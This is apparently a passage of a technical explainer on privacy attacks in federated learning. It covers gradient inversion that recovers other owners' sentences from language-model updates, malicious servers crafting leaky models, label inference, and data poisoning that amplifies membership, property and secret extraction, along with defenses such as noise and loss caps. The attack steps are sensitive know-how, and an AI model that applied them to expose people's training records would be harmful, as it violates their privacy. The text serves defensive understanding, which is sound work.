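When division doesn't work, the attacker can search for data that would have produced the same gradient. Zhu and colleagues introduced this method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The attacker starts with random data and labels, calculates their gradient on the current model, and compares it with the real one. It then changes the data slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write the search as finding the data x′ that minimise

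‖∇L(w, x′) − g‖²

where w stands for the model's parameters, ∇L(w, x′) is the gradient that the trial data would produce, and g is the gradient the attacker observed.

Wrong data can also match well. In the example above, the sums (0, 1.25) and 0.25 fit the two real patients, but they also fit a single patient (0, 5) with an error of 0.25. A real network has far more neurons, and each rules out some false answers. The attacker can rule out more using what it knows about real data. Geiping and colleagues did this for photographs in 2020. Their method compares the directions of the two gradients and favours pictures in which neighbouring pixels are similar, as they are in most photographs. Later attacks search only among pictures that an image generator can produce.

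Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some other batch gives exactly the same gradient, so the search has no unique answer. This limit seldom protects owners in practice, since 64 colour photographs of 128 × 128 pixels contain about 3.1 million numbers and ResNet-18, the network in many of their tests, has about 11 million parameters. But the searches worked well only on batches far below the limit, with fewer than about 30 pictures, each smaller than 64 × 64 pixels.

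### Text and the limit at the hidden dimension

Searching for the training data that produced an update is harder for text than for images. An attacker can darken a pixel slightly and check whether the resulting update is closer to the real one, but can't gradually change one word into another. Small mistakes also matter more in text. For example, a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

DAGER, which Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the search by testing every token in the model's vocabulary. A language model represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden dimension. As with the single neuron, the weight gradient in an early layer is a sum of errors times inputs, so each row is a mixture of the lists for the tokens in the batch. DAGER checks which tokens could be part of these mixtures, then assembles them into sentences.

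With d = 3, each token is an arrow in three-dimensional space. If the batch has two different tokens, every mixture of them lies in one plane, and the arrow for any other token will almost certainly point out of that plane. With three tokens, the mixtures usually fill the whole space, so every token in the vocabulary passes the test and the attacker learns nothing. DAGER fails in the same way once the number of tokens in the batch approaches d.

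The DAGER attack recovered text from batches of up to 128 sentences, according to *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026). But it was designed for a server that sees each owner's update separately. An owner who tries the attack sees only the combined update, which soon contains too many tokens for the model's hidden dimension. If four owners each train on 32 sentences of 16 tokens, that makes 2,048 tokens, while the small language model Pythia-160M has a hidden dimension of 768.

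### How one owner recovered the others' sentences

Shrikanth and colleagues found a way past this limit for an honest-but-curious owner. The attacker uses only what every participant receives.

It first subtracts its own part from the average, just as one of two hospitals could do to find the other's update. Suppose c owners of equal weight take part, the shared parameters move from θ to θ′ in one round, and the step size is η. The average gradient is G = (θ − θ′) / η. If the attacker's own gradient is g, the average gradient of the others is

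R = (c × G − g) / (c − 1)

If five owners' gradients average 1.2 and one of them, an attacker, contributed 2.0, the attacker can calculate that the other four averaged (5 × 1.2 − 2.0) / 4 = 1.0.

The attacker then looks for the tokens the others used. In many models, a table holds one row of parameters for each input token, and only the rows of tokens that occurred in the training text get a gradient. In one test, this step found 866 of the 921 tokens in the other owners' text and no false ones. From there the attack runs in a loop:

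1. Propose sentences. The attacker builds them one token at a time and keeps the four most promising beginnings at each step. The gradient for a token in the model's output layer is largely a sum of the model's internal states just before that token. The attacker runs a possible beginning through the model and checks whether the resulting state fits the gradient of the next token it is considering. It also gives a little weight to how natural the sentence is.
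2. Verify them. For each proposed sentence, the attacker calculates the gradient that training on it would have produced and looks for that gradient in R. At least three different tokens must match at almost the same scale, including one near the end of the sentence.
3. Subtract the verified sentences from R and start again with what is left.

Subtraction helps because the attacker can use a token to confirm a sentence only if the token's gradient comes almost entirely from that sentence. A surname that occurs only once can meet this condition immediately, but a common word such as "the" does not at first because many sentences contain it. As the attacker removes sentences, more of the remaining words occur in only one unknown sentence.

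Shrikanth and colleagues tested the attack on film reviews, medical texts and the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. On 128 film review sentences from four other owners, the first pass recovered 51 exactly. Seven more passes raised this to 100, with no false sentences. The attack recovered none when it ignored the output-layer gradients while proposing sentences, and 48 when it ignored how natural the sentences were. With up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, it recovered as many as 80.2% of the sentences exactly. Text recovered from the Enron emails included names, phone numbers and a street address.

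The earlier attacks recovered no complete sentence in any of these tests. This makes the difference look larger than it is for DAGER, because the method can't recover the last token of a sentence when a model learns to predict the next word. A sentence missing only its last token can still expose a patient.

The attack also required little computation. On a single graphics processor, it recovered at least 90% of 32 short sentences in about a minute or less, and at least 84% of 64 longer ones in 11 to 19 minutes.

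A larger group protects its records better, and it makes little difference whether the group has more owners or more records from each. With 512 sentences of eight tokens, the attack recovered 43.2% in one arrangement and 40.8% in the other. Recovery fell to almost nothing in the largest groups, because repeated words mix together too many contexts and the attack has nothing to subtract if its first pass verifies no sentence.

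Longer texts were also harder to recover. With 32 Enron texts, the attack recovered everything up to 48 tokens long, but recovery fell sharply at 96 tokens. Verification also became less reliable, with only 80% of the accepted texts exact at 64 tokens and about two thirds at 96. Since a doctor's note can easily be longer than 96 tokens, the results for short sentences probably overstate the risk to complete notes.

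The full attack works only on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which two parts of each layer process the same input in parallel. In most language models, the second part works on the output of the first, which prevents one of the calculations the attack relies on. In 12 tests on GPT-2 with more than 2,200 sentences, a reduced version recovered 38 sentences exactly but also accepted 19 wrong ones. On Mistral-7B, a larger model, it recovered seven of 32.

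Adding random noise to the updates reduced the number of recovered sentences from 100 to zero at every noise level tested. Clipping, which shrinks an update that exceeds a size limit, made no difference. If clipping shrinks the whole gradient by one factor, all its parts still match at a common scale, which the attack works out anyway. Noise changes each number separately, which removes the close matches the attack relies on. A little noise may not stop every attack, because another method might tolerate less exact matches. A guarantee against all attacks requires an amount of noise derived from differential privacy.

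The attack also failed when the server used FedAdam, a common alternative to plain averaging. In its first round, FedAdam moves nearly every parameter by about the same distance, up or down, which removes most of the information about each gradient's size. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

### A malicious server can choose a model that leaks more

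A malicious server can create a neuron that responds to only one record, while a server that follows the protocol has to wait for one to occur by chance. Suppose the malicious server gives a neuron weights of (1, 0) and a bias of −3. Then z is the number of hospital stays minus three, which is positive for the patient (4, 1) and negative for (2, 3). The neuron therefore responds only to the first patient, and division returns that patient's record.

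The server doesn't need to know the patients' values in advance, because it can give many neurons the same weights and different biases, so that each has its own cut-off. With a bias of −1, the neuron responds to both patients. If the server also sets the later layers so that each record causes the same error in both neurons, the two neurons' gradients differ only by the contribution of the record (2, 3). Subtracting one gradient from the other isolates that record.

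An attacker has to know when a slice between two cut-offs holds exactly one record. Diana and colleagues provide a test for this, so the attacking server can stop dividing those slices and concentrate on the others in the next round. Their attack needs only the range of possible values for each field, not a sample of similar data, but they assume that owners take one training step on all their data and load the server's model without checking it.

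A server can recover far more records from the updates by changing only the model's biases. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi set the biases so that some neurons respond to one record, others to two, and others to more. The server can then recover one record and subtract its contribution to recover the next. On batches of 300 motion records from phones, a server that sent an ordinary model recovered 9.1% of the records. When it used one batch of similar data to set the biases, it recovered all of them.

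Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that owners can usually notice such manipulation. Some early attacks add a layer at the front of the network. Standard software then reports an error or ignores the layer, because it doesn't match the owner's copy of the network. Other attacks set the filters in the first layers to pass a picture through unchanged. An owner can detect this by checking whether a single number dominates each filter.

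The owner can also check the gradients by calculating each record's gradient separately and dividing the size of the largest by the combined size of the others. If four records have gradients of size 3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is 10, which suggests that the model is magnifying one record. In Wang and Li's test, however, this ratio stayed near zero during an attack that separates many records at once, because no single record stood out, although the altered parameters followed an obvious pattern.

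The hardest attack to detect in Wang and Li's review is SEER, in which the server trains the leaking model together with a secret decoder. The parameters contain no obvious pattern because nobody sets them by hand. SEER can extract a picture from a batch of 512, but Wang and Li argue that the attack depends on the owner taking only one training step and on batch normalisation, a type of layer that many newer networks no longer use. They also propose a statistical check of the parameters before training starts.

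These checks protect owners who can run them. A drug company's engineers can inspect every model it receives, but a phone user would have to rely on the app, which is often written by the company that runs the server. The checks also have to be updated as new attacks appear. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi published their attack after Wang and Li's review, and one version of it leaves the weights at ordinary random values and changes only the biases.

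### Do the attacks need unrealistic conditions?

Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that gradient inversion poses little threat to real systems. They tested honest-but-curious servers that search for pictures whose gradients match the shared updates, and found that the search fails under several ordinary conditions.

The most important obstacle to reconstructing training data from an update is that owners usually take many training steps before they send one. The attacker sees only the total change, although every step after the first started from a slightly different model. With eight small photographs, the reconstruction's visual distance from the original rose from 0.005 after one step to 0.04 after two, 0.12 after four and 0.23 after eight. Du and colleagues regard anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The OpenFold3 partners exchanged updates after every ten steps. That would be enough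 to stop these attacks on photographs, but the photograph results don't show how well it protects protein structures.

Reconstruction also depends on the stage of training. In one network, it failed after about 15 of 100 rounds. The single-neuron example helps explain why. Once the model predicts a record well, its error may be as small as 0.0001, so the gradients are (0.0002, 0.0003) and 0.0001. Dividing the first two by the third exactly still gives the record, (2, 3), but a tiny amount of rounding can ruin the result. Owners can also round on purpose. In one test, storing each number of the update in two bits, which allows only four values, stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. Clipping had almost no effect, as in the later tests on text.

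Even reconstructions that looked good often lost the private details. The attacker could recover the outline of a photographed clock but not the time it showed. Numbers and words in pictures disappeared too.

However, these protections proved fragile in some of the same tests. In GoogLeNet, an image network, an attacker who used the gradients of a block with just 2.27% of the parameters recovered a better image than one who used the whole gradient, so sending only part of an update is not necessarily safer. Connections that skip over layers, a common design feature, also made networks much easier to attack.

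Two of the arguments from 2024 look weaker after the attacks of 2026. One was that large batches hide individual records. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered most of 128 ImageNet photographs exactly, without changing the model. This shows that large batches don't always hide records, but the attack used a two-layer network and a single training step, the kind of conditions Du and colleagues called unrealistic.

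Shrikanth and colleagues attacked language models that were learning to predict one word after another, with several owners' gradients already mixed together. Such models had been considered difficult targets because of this task and the large amounts of text they train on. The attacked models had already been trained extensively before the owners began, so owners can't assume that a mature model is safe. Recovery did not change across 20 settings with different step sizes and numbers of steps between updates. When the steps are small, the model hardly changes between them, so several steps may look much like one large step.

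Many owners of text who fine-tune large models are still protected from this attack because they train only a small set of added parameters, as with LoRA. Their updates usually leave out the input table and output layer that the attack reads. Shrikanth and colleagues tested only the case in which owners train all the parameters.

The evidence therefore still supports Du and colleagues when hospitals train a deep image network for many steps between updates and round the results. It no longer does when a few firms jointly train all the parameters of a language model on short private texts, at least if the model's design allows the attack. In both cases, one attack's failure doesn't rule out that another method would succeed.

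Adding noise protects owners more broadly, but it also slows or spoils training. As the model approaches its best parameters, the true gradients shrink but the noise doesn't, so the noise eventually determines where the model moves. Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so the model keeps moving in a useful direction. They also prove that any data exactly matching the altered gradient must differ from the real data by at least a certain amount. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who expects the noise and looks for plausible data that match only roughly.

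### When the owners hold different columns

When the data is split by columns, owners often exchange a separate value for each person, so individual values aren't hidden in a sum. Suppose an insurer that holds people's claims and a hospital that knows who fell ill train a model to predict illness. For each person, the insurer sends the hospital a score calculated from its fields. The hospital adds a score from its own fields, converts the total into a probability p, and compares p with the true label y (1 for ill, 0 for healthy).

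The insurer needs to know how to improve its part of the model. With the usual loss for such predictions, the error for each person is

δ = p − y

If the model gives someone a 20% chance of illness and the person is healthy, the hospital returns 0.2. If the person is ill, it returns 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Since the predicted probability lies between 0 and 1, the error is negative for everyone who is ill and positive for everyone who is healthy. The insurer can tell each diagnosis from the sign, without search or special knowledge of the model. Researchers call this label inference.

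With more than two possible diagnoses, the error is a list with one number per diagnosis, and only the true diagnosis has a negative number. If the hospital puts extra layers between the insurer's score and the prediction, the insurer can no longer read the diagnosis directly from the sign. But the returned gradients may still fall into groups by diagnosis, and an insurer that already knows a few patients' diagnoses could work out which diagnosis each group represents.

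The hospital can learn about the insurer's fields too. Suppose a customer's two fields are 2 and 3, and the insurer's score is a weighted sum of them. With weights of (1, 1) in one round and (1, 2) in the next, the scores are 5 and 8. If the hospital knows the weights, it can subtract 5 from 8 to get the second field, 3, and then subtract 3 from 5 to get the first, 2. This is much harder if the insurer keeps its weights secret.

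Sending only the total gradient for a large batch would reveal less to the insurer, but the insurer needs each person's error to calculate that total from its own fields. The two parties would have to do this calculation under encryption or secure multi-party computation (MPC) so that neither sees the values for individual people.

### What data protection authorities ask of owners

In *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection authority warn against treating updates as anonymous. Under their guidance, the organisation responsible for each project must determine, when it designs the system, whether anyone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the owners exchange. If so, it must add safeguards.

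The guide describes reconstruction as complicated, likely to work for only a fraction of the data, and perhaps impossible in most cases. It also describes models as leaking more early in training, as Du and colleagues found for pictures. EDPS says the guide doesn't represent its policy position, so owners can't treat it as a ruling that their updates are safe.

In Britain, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) more specifically advises organisations to assess whether an attacker could observe the gradients, follow the model's changes over time, see a single participant's update, or manipulate the model. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues requires only following the model's changes over time, which every data owner in ordinary federated learning can do.

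Recovering a fraction of the data can be serious if that fraction consists of the most unusual patients. An assessment of the privacy risk made at the start can also become outdated. A participant who saved the shared model before and after each round in 2025 can try attacks developed in 2026 on those files, and the data owners cannot take the updates back.

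## Poisoning used to expose other owners' records

An owner who wants to learn about its partners' data can study the finished model, but it can also choose the training records it contributes so that the model leaks more about theirs. Some older attacks in computer security also work by altering data in order to read it. In one attack on encryption, the attacker changes an encrypted message, watches how the recipient's system reacts, and works out the original text. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2022 that a similar approach works on training data.

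Poisoning adds one step to the inference game described earlier. After the challenger picks an item from the candidates, the attacker, who doesn't know the choice, submits its own records. The challenger then trains the model on these as well.

The attacker adds its records once, before training starts, and afterwards only queries the model. It knows how the group trains the model and can get similar data, but never sees the other owners' records. An owner can therefore carry out the attack while following every step of a secure protocol.

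### Why correct copies don't help

Adding correct copies of a patient's record to the training data makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether the real record was there. In the likelihood-ratio example, the unusual patient's record raised the probability of the correct diagnosis from about 88% to 98.2%. If the attacker added ten correct copies, the probability might be 99.8% without her real record and 99.9% with it, because the copies alone would be enough for the model to memorise her case.

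The attacker needs her real record to have more influence, meaning that its presence or absence should change some answer as much as possible.

### A tie that one record decides

An attacker can make this influence perfect for one simple type of model, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all the training records. To classify a new case, the classifier finds the k most similar records and returns their most common label.

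Suppose k is 3, and the target is a patient aged 52 with a blood pressure of 150 who has heart disease. The attacker adds three records:

- her age and blood pressure with the right diagnosis, ill
- her age and blood pressure with the wrong diagnosis, healthy
- age 52 and a blood pressure of 150.1, also labelled healthy

It then asks the model about a patient aged 52 with a blood pressure of 150.

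| Her real record | The three nearest records | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the data | Real record (ill), first copy (ill), second copy (healthy) | Ill |
| Not in the data | First copy (ill), second copy (healthy), close neighbour (healthy) | Healthy |

The model answers correctly only if the target's real record is present. The attack never fails as long as no other honest record is as close to the target's as the attacker's third record. For a larger odd k, the attacker adds k − 1 copies of the target's record, half with the right label, and one close neighbour with the wrong label.

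Without poisoning, this patient's record might not leak at all. If the data contains many similar patients who are also ill, removing her record changes none of the model's answers, so no set of questions could reveal whether it was there. Tramèr and colleagues use such cases to prove that poisoning can create a leak where there was none.

They also tested support vector machines, classifiers that in some versions store the training records nearest the boundary between two classes. Anyone who has the model's parameters can read those records. With 2,000 honest records, one such model stored 176 of them. After the attacker added 200 mislabelled records, it stored 642.

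### Mislabelled copies in a neural network

A neural network has no exact tie to exploit, so the attacker uses a cruder method: adding several copies of the target record, all with the same wrong label. The network learns to predict that label for the target. If the real record is also in the training data, it noticeably shifts the prediction back towards the correct label.

One photograph of a ship in CIFAR-10 illustrates the effect. Without poisoning, networks trained on the photograph gave the correct class a probability between 99.99% and 100%, and networks trained without it gave between 99.98% and 100%, so an attacker could not reliably tell the two groups apart. Adding 16 mislabelled copies to the training data changed these ranges to 0.4% to 28.5% for networks trained on the original photograph and 0% to 2.4% for the others, so any probability above 2.4% indicated that the original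 was in the training data.

Tramèr and colleagues picked 250 photographs at random as targets and ran the likelihood-ratio test. The comparison models' training data included the same mislabelled copies.

| Measure | Data | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | CIFAR-10 | 7% | 59% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 22% | 69% |
| False-positive rate when the attack finds half the members | CIFAR-10 | 24% | 0.05% |
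| | CIFAR-100 | 2.5% | 0.025% |

Reaching 59% took eight mislabeled copies of each target record, about 0.03% of the training data. A single copy raised the share of members found by a factor of 1.75. The wrong label could be almost any class, but every copy of a target needed the same one. When the copies carried different wrong labels, the attack did worse than with no poisoning, because the network spread its probability over many classes and the real record made little difference.

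Poisoning mostly harms people whose records would otherwise be safe. For the 5% of photographs that were hardest to attack, adding four poisoned copies raised the share of members the test found from 0.1% to 43%. For the easiest 5%, the test already found 73% of members, and poisoning added little. A patient therefore can't rely on having typical symptoms to protect her record if an attacker targets it.

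The attack also takes less computation, because with 16 copies nearly the same cut-off works for every photograph. An attacker who applied one cut-off to all the photographs, without training any comparison models, still found 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without poisoning, the same method found 0.1% of members.

The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 88% when the training data contained up to 16 mislabelled copies of each of 250 target photographs, or up to 4,000 in total. A consortium might notice such a drop. An attacker with one target adds only eight or 16 records, which should be much harder to detect from accuracy alone.

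### Exposing all of a partner's records

An owner with a large share of the data can attack every record of the others at once. Tramèr and colleagues simulated two owners with 12,500 photographs each. The attacker contributed ordinary photographs all labelled as the same class, so the victim's photographs of any other class contradicted half the data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of the victim's records that the test found rose from 9% to 16%. The false-positive rate at which the test found half of the victim's records fell from 24% to 3%.

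This effect is much weaker than that of a targeted attack, and anyone who looked at the labels would see it immediately. But two hospitals training under secure multi-party computation can't see each other's labels. The other hospital would more likely notice a sharp fall in the joint model's accuracy, and by then the attacker may have the model.

### Missing fields and secret numbers

The same poisoning method helps with attribute inference. Suppose the attacker knows everything in a census record except whether the person is a man or a woman, and the model predicts income. The attacker adds copies of both versions of the record to the training data, labelled with the wrong income. These copies push the model towards the wrong income for both versions, but the real record corrects mainly the prediction for the true one. The attacker compares the two predictions to infer the person's sex.

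With 16 copies, the poisoning attack found 30% of the women among the targets while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the men. An existing attack without poisoning found 1% of the women at the same error rate. To find half the women, the existing attack wrongly flagged 39% of the men, while the poisoning attack wrongly flagged 1.2%.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether these attacks revealed more than could be guessed from the other fields by comparing them with a simple prediction of gender from those fields, made without access to the model. The attack without poisoning did worse than this prediction, so it gave no evidence of a leak. The poisoning attack did better than the prediction when it used at least four copies. When the missing field was whether the person was married, the poisoning attack did better only at low false-positive rates, and the simple prediction was better above 5%.

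In language models, the attacker can try to recover secrets with many possible values. The researchers placed random six-digit numbers in the training text of a small GPT-2 model, each after a passage of about 500 characters. A sentence has no label to falsify, so the attacker repeated the known passage 64 times, followed by a row of zeros. This trained the model to predict zeros there, which made the true number stand out more. The attacker also chose passages in which the next word was hard for the model to predict. Together these steps cut the median number of guesses needed to find a secret from 9,018 to 230. Within 100 guesses, the attacker found 42% of the secrets, up from 10%.

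Much of this gain depends on choosing the text in front of the secret, which few attackers can do. When the attacker could add the 64 sentences but not choose this text, the average leak rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, which cuts the guesses needed by a factor of about 3.5. In a consortium, every owner knows from the common data format what text comes before a patient's number, but only the owner who drafts the format can choose it. An attacker who knew just the last eight tokens before the secret, about six words, still gained something from poisoning.

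### Putting a cap on the loss

These attacks work because a record that contradicts the rest of the data has a high loss and so strongly influences the model. Tramèr and colleagues tried to defend against them by capping each record's loss during training, with mixed results.

With a cap of 1, a single mislabelled copy still helped the attacker. But when the attacker allowed few false positives, adding more copies made the attack less effective than not poisoning at all, because the real record could no longer influence the model enough to offset them. The attack without poisoning worked almost as well as before, as did the one in which a partner mislabels half the data.

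A cap of 0.001 reduced the ordinary attack to little better than chance. With the cap in place, poisoning still raised the attack's success by up to three times, and the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%. Differential privacy limits each record's influence more strictly, and this limit is proven to hold for poisoned datasets too.

### Learning a statistic of the others' data

In 2021, a year before this work on single records, Chase and colleagues used poisoning for property inference. Their attacker adds records that have the property it wants to measure and gives them all the same label.

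Suppose several companies train a spam filter on 1,000 emails, and one of them wants to know how many of the others' 900 emails have a negative tone. That company contributes the other 100, all negative and all labelled as spam. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the negative emails are all of one borderline kind, of which 35% are really spam.

If 30% of the others' 900 emails are negative, there are 270 negative emails, of which 94.5 are spam on average. With the attacker's 100 negative spam emails added, the share of spam among negative emails is 194.5 / 370 = 53%, so the filter classifies a negative email as spam. If 70% are negative, the share is (220.5 + 100) / 730 = 44%, and the filter lets a negative email through. The attacker sends the filter a negative email and learns from its classification whether 30% or 70% of the others' emails are negative.

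In general, let p be the attacker's share of the training data, t the share of the others' records that have the property, and q the honest probability of the chosen label. Poisoning changes that probability from q to

(p + t(1 − p)q) / (p + t(1 − p))

The smaller t is, the closer this comes to 1. With p = 10%, the attacker can use an email to distinguish t = 30% from t = 70% if q is between about 31% and 42%. The attacker finds such borderline cases by training several models of its own and looking for records on which they disagree.

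Chase and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds with high probability if there are enough such cases and the training method comes close to the best possible classifier on both the honest and the poisoned data. So a model that generalises well is easier to attack. In membership inference, by contrast, models usually leak more when they fit their training data too closely.

The table shows how often the attack chose correctly between two possible shares in tests on census data. The attacker saw the model's answers but not their probabilities.

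| Property | Possible shares | No poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 40% or 60% | 61% | 99% (3% of records poisoned) |
| Black | 10% or 25% | 55% | 97% (5%) |
| A random yes-or-no field | 5% or 15% | 50% | 100% (5%) |

The random field was unrelated to every other field, including income, which the model predicted. An attack without poisoning was right about the random field only 52% of the time, even though it could read all of the model's parameters. Without poisoning, property inference depends mostly on relationships the model is supposed to learn, but an attacker who can add records can create a new one.

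The attack was right every time on a network with one hidden layer, but only 81% of the time on a network with five layers. Using ten times as much training data and more comparison models raised this to 92%. Too much poisoning also makes the attack less accurate. In one test on emails, this happened once about 30% of the data was poisoned, because the poisoned records began to obscure the ones the attacker was targeting.

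### A cheaper attack on the same statistics

The 2021 attack needed up to about 500 comparison models for the best results. *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to at most four for each possible share. Its attacker also looks at the model's probabilities for as many as 1,000 records with the property, so each comparison model provides many measurements instead of one.

Suppose an attacker wants to learn whether 1% or 3.5% of a dataset's 10,000 records belong to women in sales, 5% of whom earn a high income. The attacker adds 40 records of such women, all labeled as high earners. If the dataset has 100 real records of women in sales, the share of high earners among them becomes (5 + 40) / 140 = 32%. If it has 350, the share becomes (17.5 + 40) / 390 = 15%. The model's predicted probabilities of high income for these women shift in the same way, and the attacker checks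 which of the two figures they are closer to. In a test with these two shares and 0.4% of the data poisoned, the attack was right 96% of the time.

The attack can also reveal whether the training data includes any members of a small group. With eight poisoned records, it detected with more than 95% accuracy whether the data included, for example, anyone from Germany. A hospital's competitor could use this to find out whether the hospital treats any patients with a certain rare disease.

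On the census data, SNAP took 13.6 seconds and the older attack took 768.2. Both attacks were used to determine whether 30% or 50% of the people were women. With 3% of the data poisoned, SNAP was right 91% of the time and the older attack 57%. The 57% is surprisingly low, since Chase and colleagues reported 99% for a gap of the same size with the same amount of poisoning. SNAP's gain in speed is therefore probably more certain than its gain in accuracy.

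An attacker can also estimate what share of the records has some property without starting from two candidate values. The attacker guesses 50%, trains comparison models on data with that share, checks whether their probabilities match the real model's, and raises or lowers the guess. For people in the construction industry, who made up 3.0% of the data, the estimate was 32.6% without poisoning and 3.1% with 1% poisoning. Results for large groups are harder to judge because the search starts at 50%. For example, the attack estimated the share of women at 50.0% when it was 52.1%.

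### When the model gives only a decision

A bank may tell an applicant only that it has refused a loan, without giving a probability. Withholding the probability doesn't stop the property attack of 2021, but it does stop the attack that uses a fixed number of mislabelled copies. In the example of the ship, 16 copies pushed the probability of the correct class below 29% even when the real photograph was in the data. The network's answer would almost certainly be wrong whether or not the photograph was there, so an attacker would learn nothing from it. In *Chameleon* (2023), Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues added such copies to an existing attack that uses only labels. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of members the attack found dropped from about 1% to zero.

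Their own attack chooses the number of copies separately for each target:

1. The attacker trains eight comparison models without the target and notes the average probability they give to its correct label.
2. It adds one mislabelled copy and trains again, and repeats this until the average falls to 15% or less.
3. It contributes that number of copies to the joint training.
4. It asks the finished model about the target and 64 slightly altered versions of it, such as a mirrored photograph. If most answers are right, the real record was probably in the data.

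At that point, a model trained without the target usually misclassifies it, while a model trained with it often still classifies it correctly. The table compares this attack with the best earlier attack that uses only labels, again at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Data | Earlier attack | With chosen copies | Average copies per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1.1% | 11.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3% | 22.8% | 1.4 |
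| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 52.5% | 0.6 |

On CIFAR-100, many targets needed no poisoned copies, presumably because models not trained on them already misclassified them. The models' accuracy fell by less than 2%. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't stop the attacker from identifying training records.

### Secrets the attacker has never seen

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) attacked language models in federated learning. In their setup, one of ten owners is malicious. It knows that another owner's data contain a form with, for example, Alice's social security number, and it knows the form's wording but not the number.

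The attacker writes 100 copies of the form with random numbers in them. It then trains in reverse on these decoys to forge an update that makes each one less likely. Meanwhile, the honest owner's ordinary training makes the real number more likely. The real number ends up as by far the most likely continuation, and the attacker gets it by giving the finished model the start of the form.

The researchers tried this with 100 secrets in each of nine language models. Without the attack, each model gave more than a 50% probability to at most 7% of the secrets. With the attack, that share was 83% to 100%. Most models did about as well as before on standard reasoning tests, although Llama 3.2's average score fell from 52.8% to 49.0%, which its owners might notice.

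Two features of the study make its result hard to apply to real projects. First, each owner made ten passes over its data in each of 80 rounds, for a total of 800, and even far fewer repetitions make records easier to expose. Second, in the formal description, the attacker draws decoys from numbers close to the secret. An attacker who doesn't know the secret can do this only if "close" covers every possible number, as it seems to in the example with random numbers.

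Attackers who can't forge updates can instead put a short, specially computed string of tokens in front of each decoy, so that ordinary training on the decoy has roughly the effect of training in reverse. This exposed up to 86% of the secrets. The attacker needs a model of the same design to compute the strings. About 100 decoys per secret worked best, while 50 had little effect and 500 weakened the attack.

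### Does the attacker have to know its target?

Most attacks on single records require the attacker to choose a person before training starts and to know nearly everything in that person's record. The attacker also needs separate poisoned records for each person, so testing 1,000 people with eight copies each takes 8,000 poisoned records. This makes poisoning suitable for targeting a few people but poorly suited to finding patients across a whole city.

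For those few people, the knowledge may be easy to get. A hospital often has its own file on a patient who has also been to another hospital, and the two files needn't match exactly for the attack to work. When Tramèr and colleagues gave the attacker a different photograph of a similar object, often the same object from another angle, the share of members it found fell by a factor of less than 1.6.

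Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, drop the requirement for language models. They studied a company that further trains a language model on questions and answers from many users. One user wants to recover the other users' questions and knows only that they are about mathematics or programming.

This attacker contributes ordinary question-and-answer pairs. For each pair, it adds a second example in which the prompt asks for a question about a topic, such as matrices, and the reply is the question from that pair. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data. After training, the attacker asks it for questions on about 400 topics, an average of 100 times each.

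With 50 poisoned examples among some 5,000 honest ones, the most affected model reproduced 8.84% of the other users' questions almost word for word (about 450), up from 2.38% (about 120). Before this further training, the model had produced only 0.04%, so nearly all of the questions came from the users' data. However, the attacker gets around 40,000 replies and cannot be sure which are real. This is a bigger problem for someone looking for facts about a person than for a rival who wants good training questions.

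### Would anyone notice?

Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to hide their poisoned records. A simple search for duplicates would find eight identical photographs with the same wrong label. When the researchers added noise to the copies or rotated them, the attack became weaker.

An attacker can also poison the data without using wrong labels. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) tested correctly labelled pictures altered so that the network processes them much like mislabelled ones. For one image classifier, these pictures raised the AUC of membership inference against a chosen class from 0.578 to 0.870, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.7%. Mislabelled pictures exposed more but are easier to notice.

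Furukawa and Oprea's poisoned questions contain nothing false or harmful, and filters missed most of them. The best filter tested caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and almost two thirds of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. A language model that judged each example's quality caught 4%.

All of these checks require someone to read the contributions. In federated learning and under MPC, only the owner of each contribution can do that, so even crude copies may pass. Voting among separately trained models, as in SafeNet, offers some protection without such checks, because no model is trained on both the attacker's copies and the real record. But an attacker with several votes could try to bring a case close to a tie, so that the vote of the victim's model determines the result, much as in the nearest-neighbour example.

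### The same attack on different models

An attack may not do as much harm to a consortium's model as it did in a published test. Furukawa and Oprea tested their attack on four language models and two sets of questions, with 100 poisoned examples each time. The table shows the share of other users' questions that the models reproduced almost word for word, without and with poisoning.

| Model | Mathematics | Mathematics and programming |
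|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.84% → 6.48% | 1.19% → 1.28% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 2.38% → 8.44% | 1.84% → 2.59% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2.31% → 2.77% | 1.90% → 6.07% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion parameters | 1.85% → 4.47% | 1.21% → 5.53% |

Poisoning made both Qwen models leak much more on the first set, mathematics, but hardly more on the second. The pattern was reversed for Llama, so a group that tested only Llama on mathematics would have concluded that the attack barely works.

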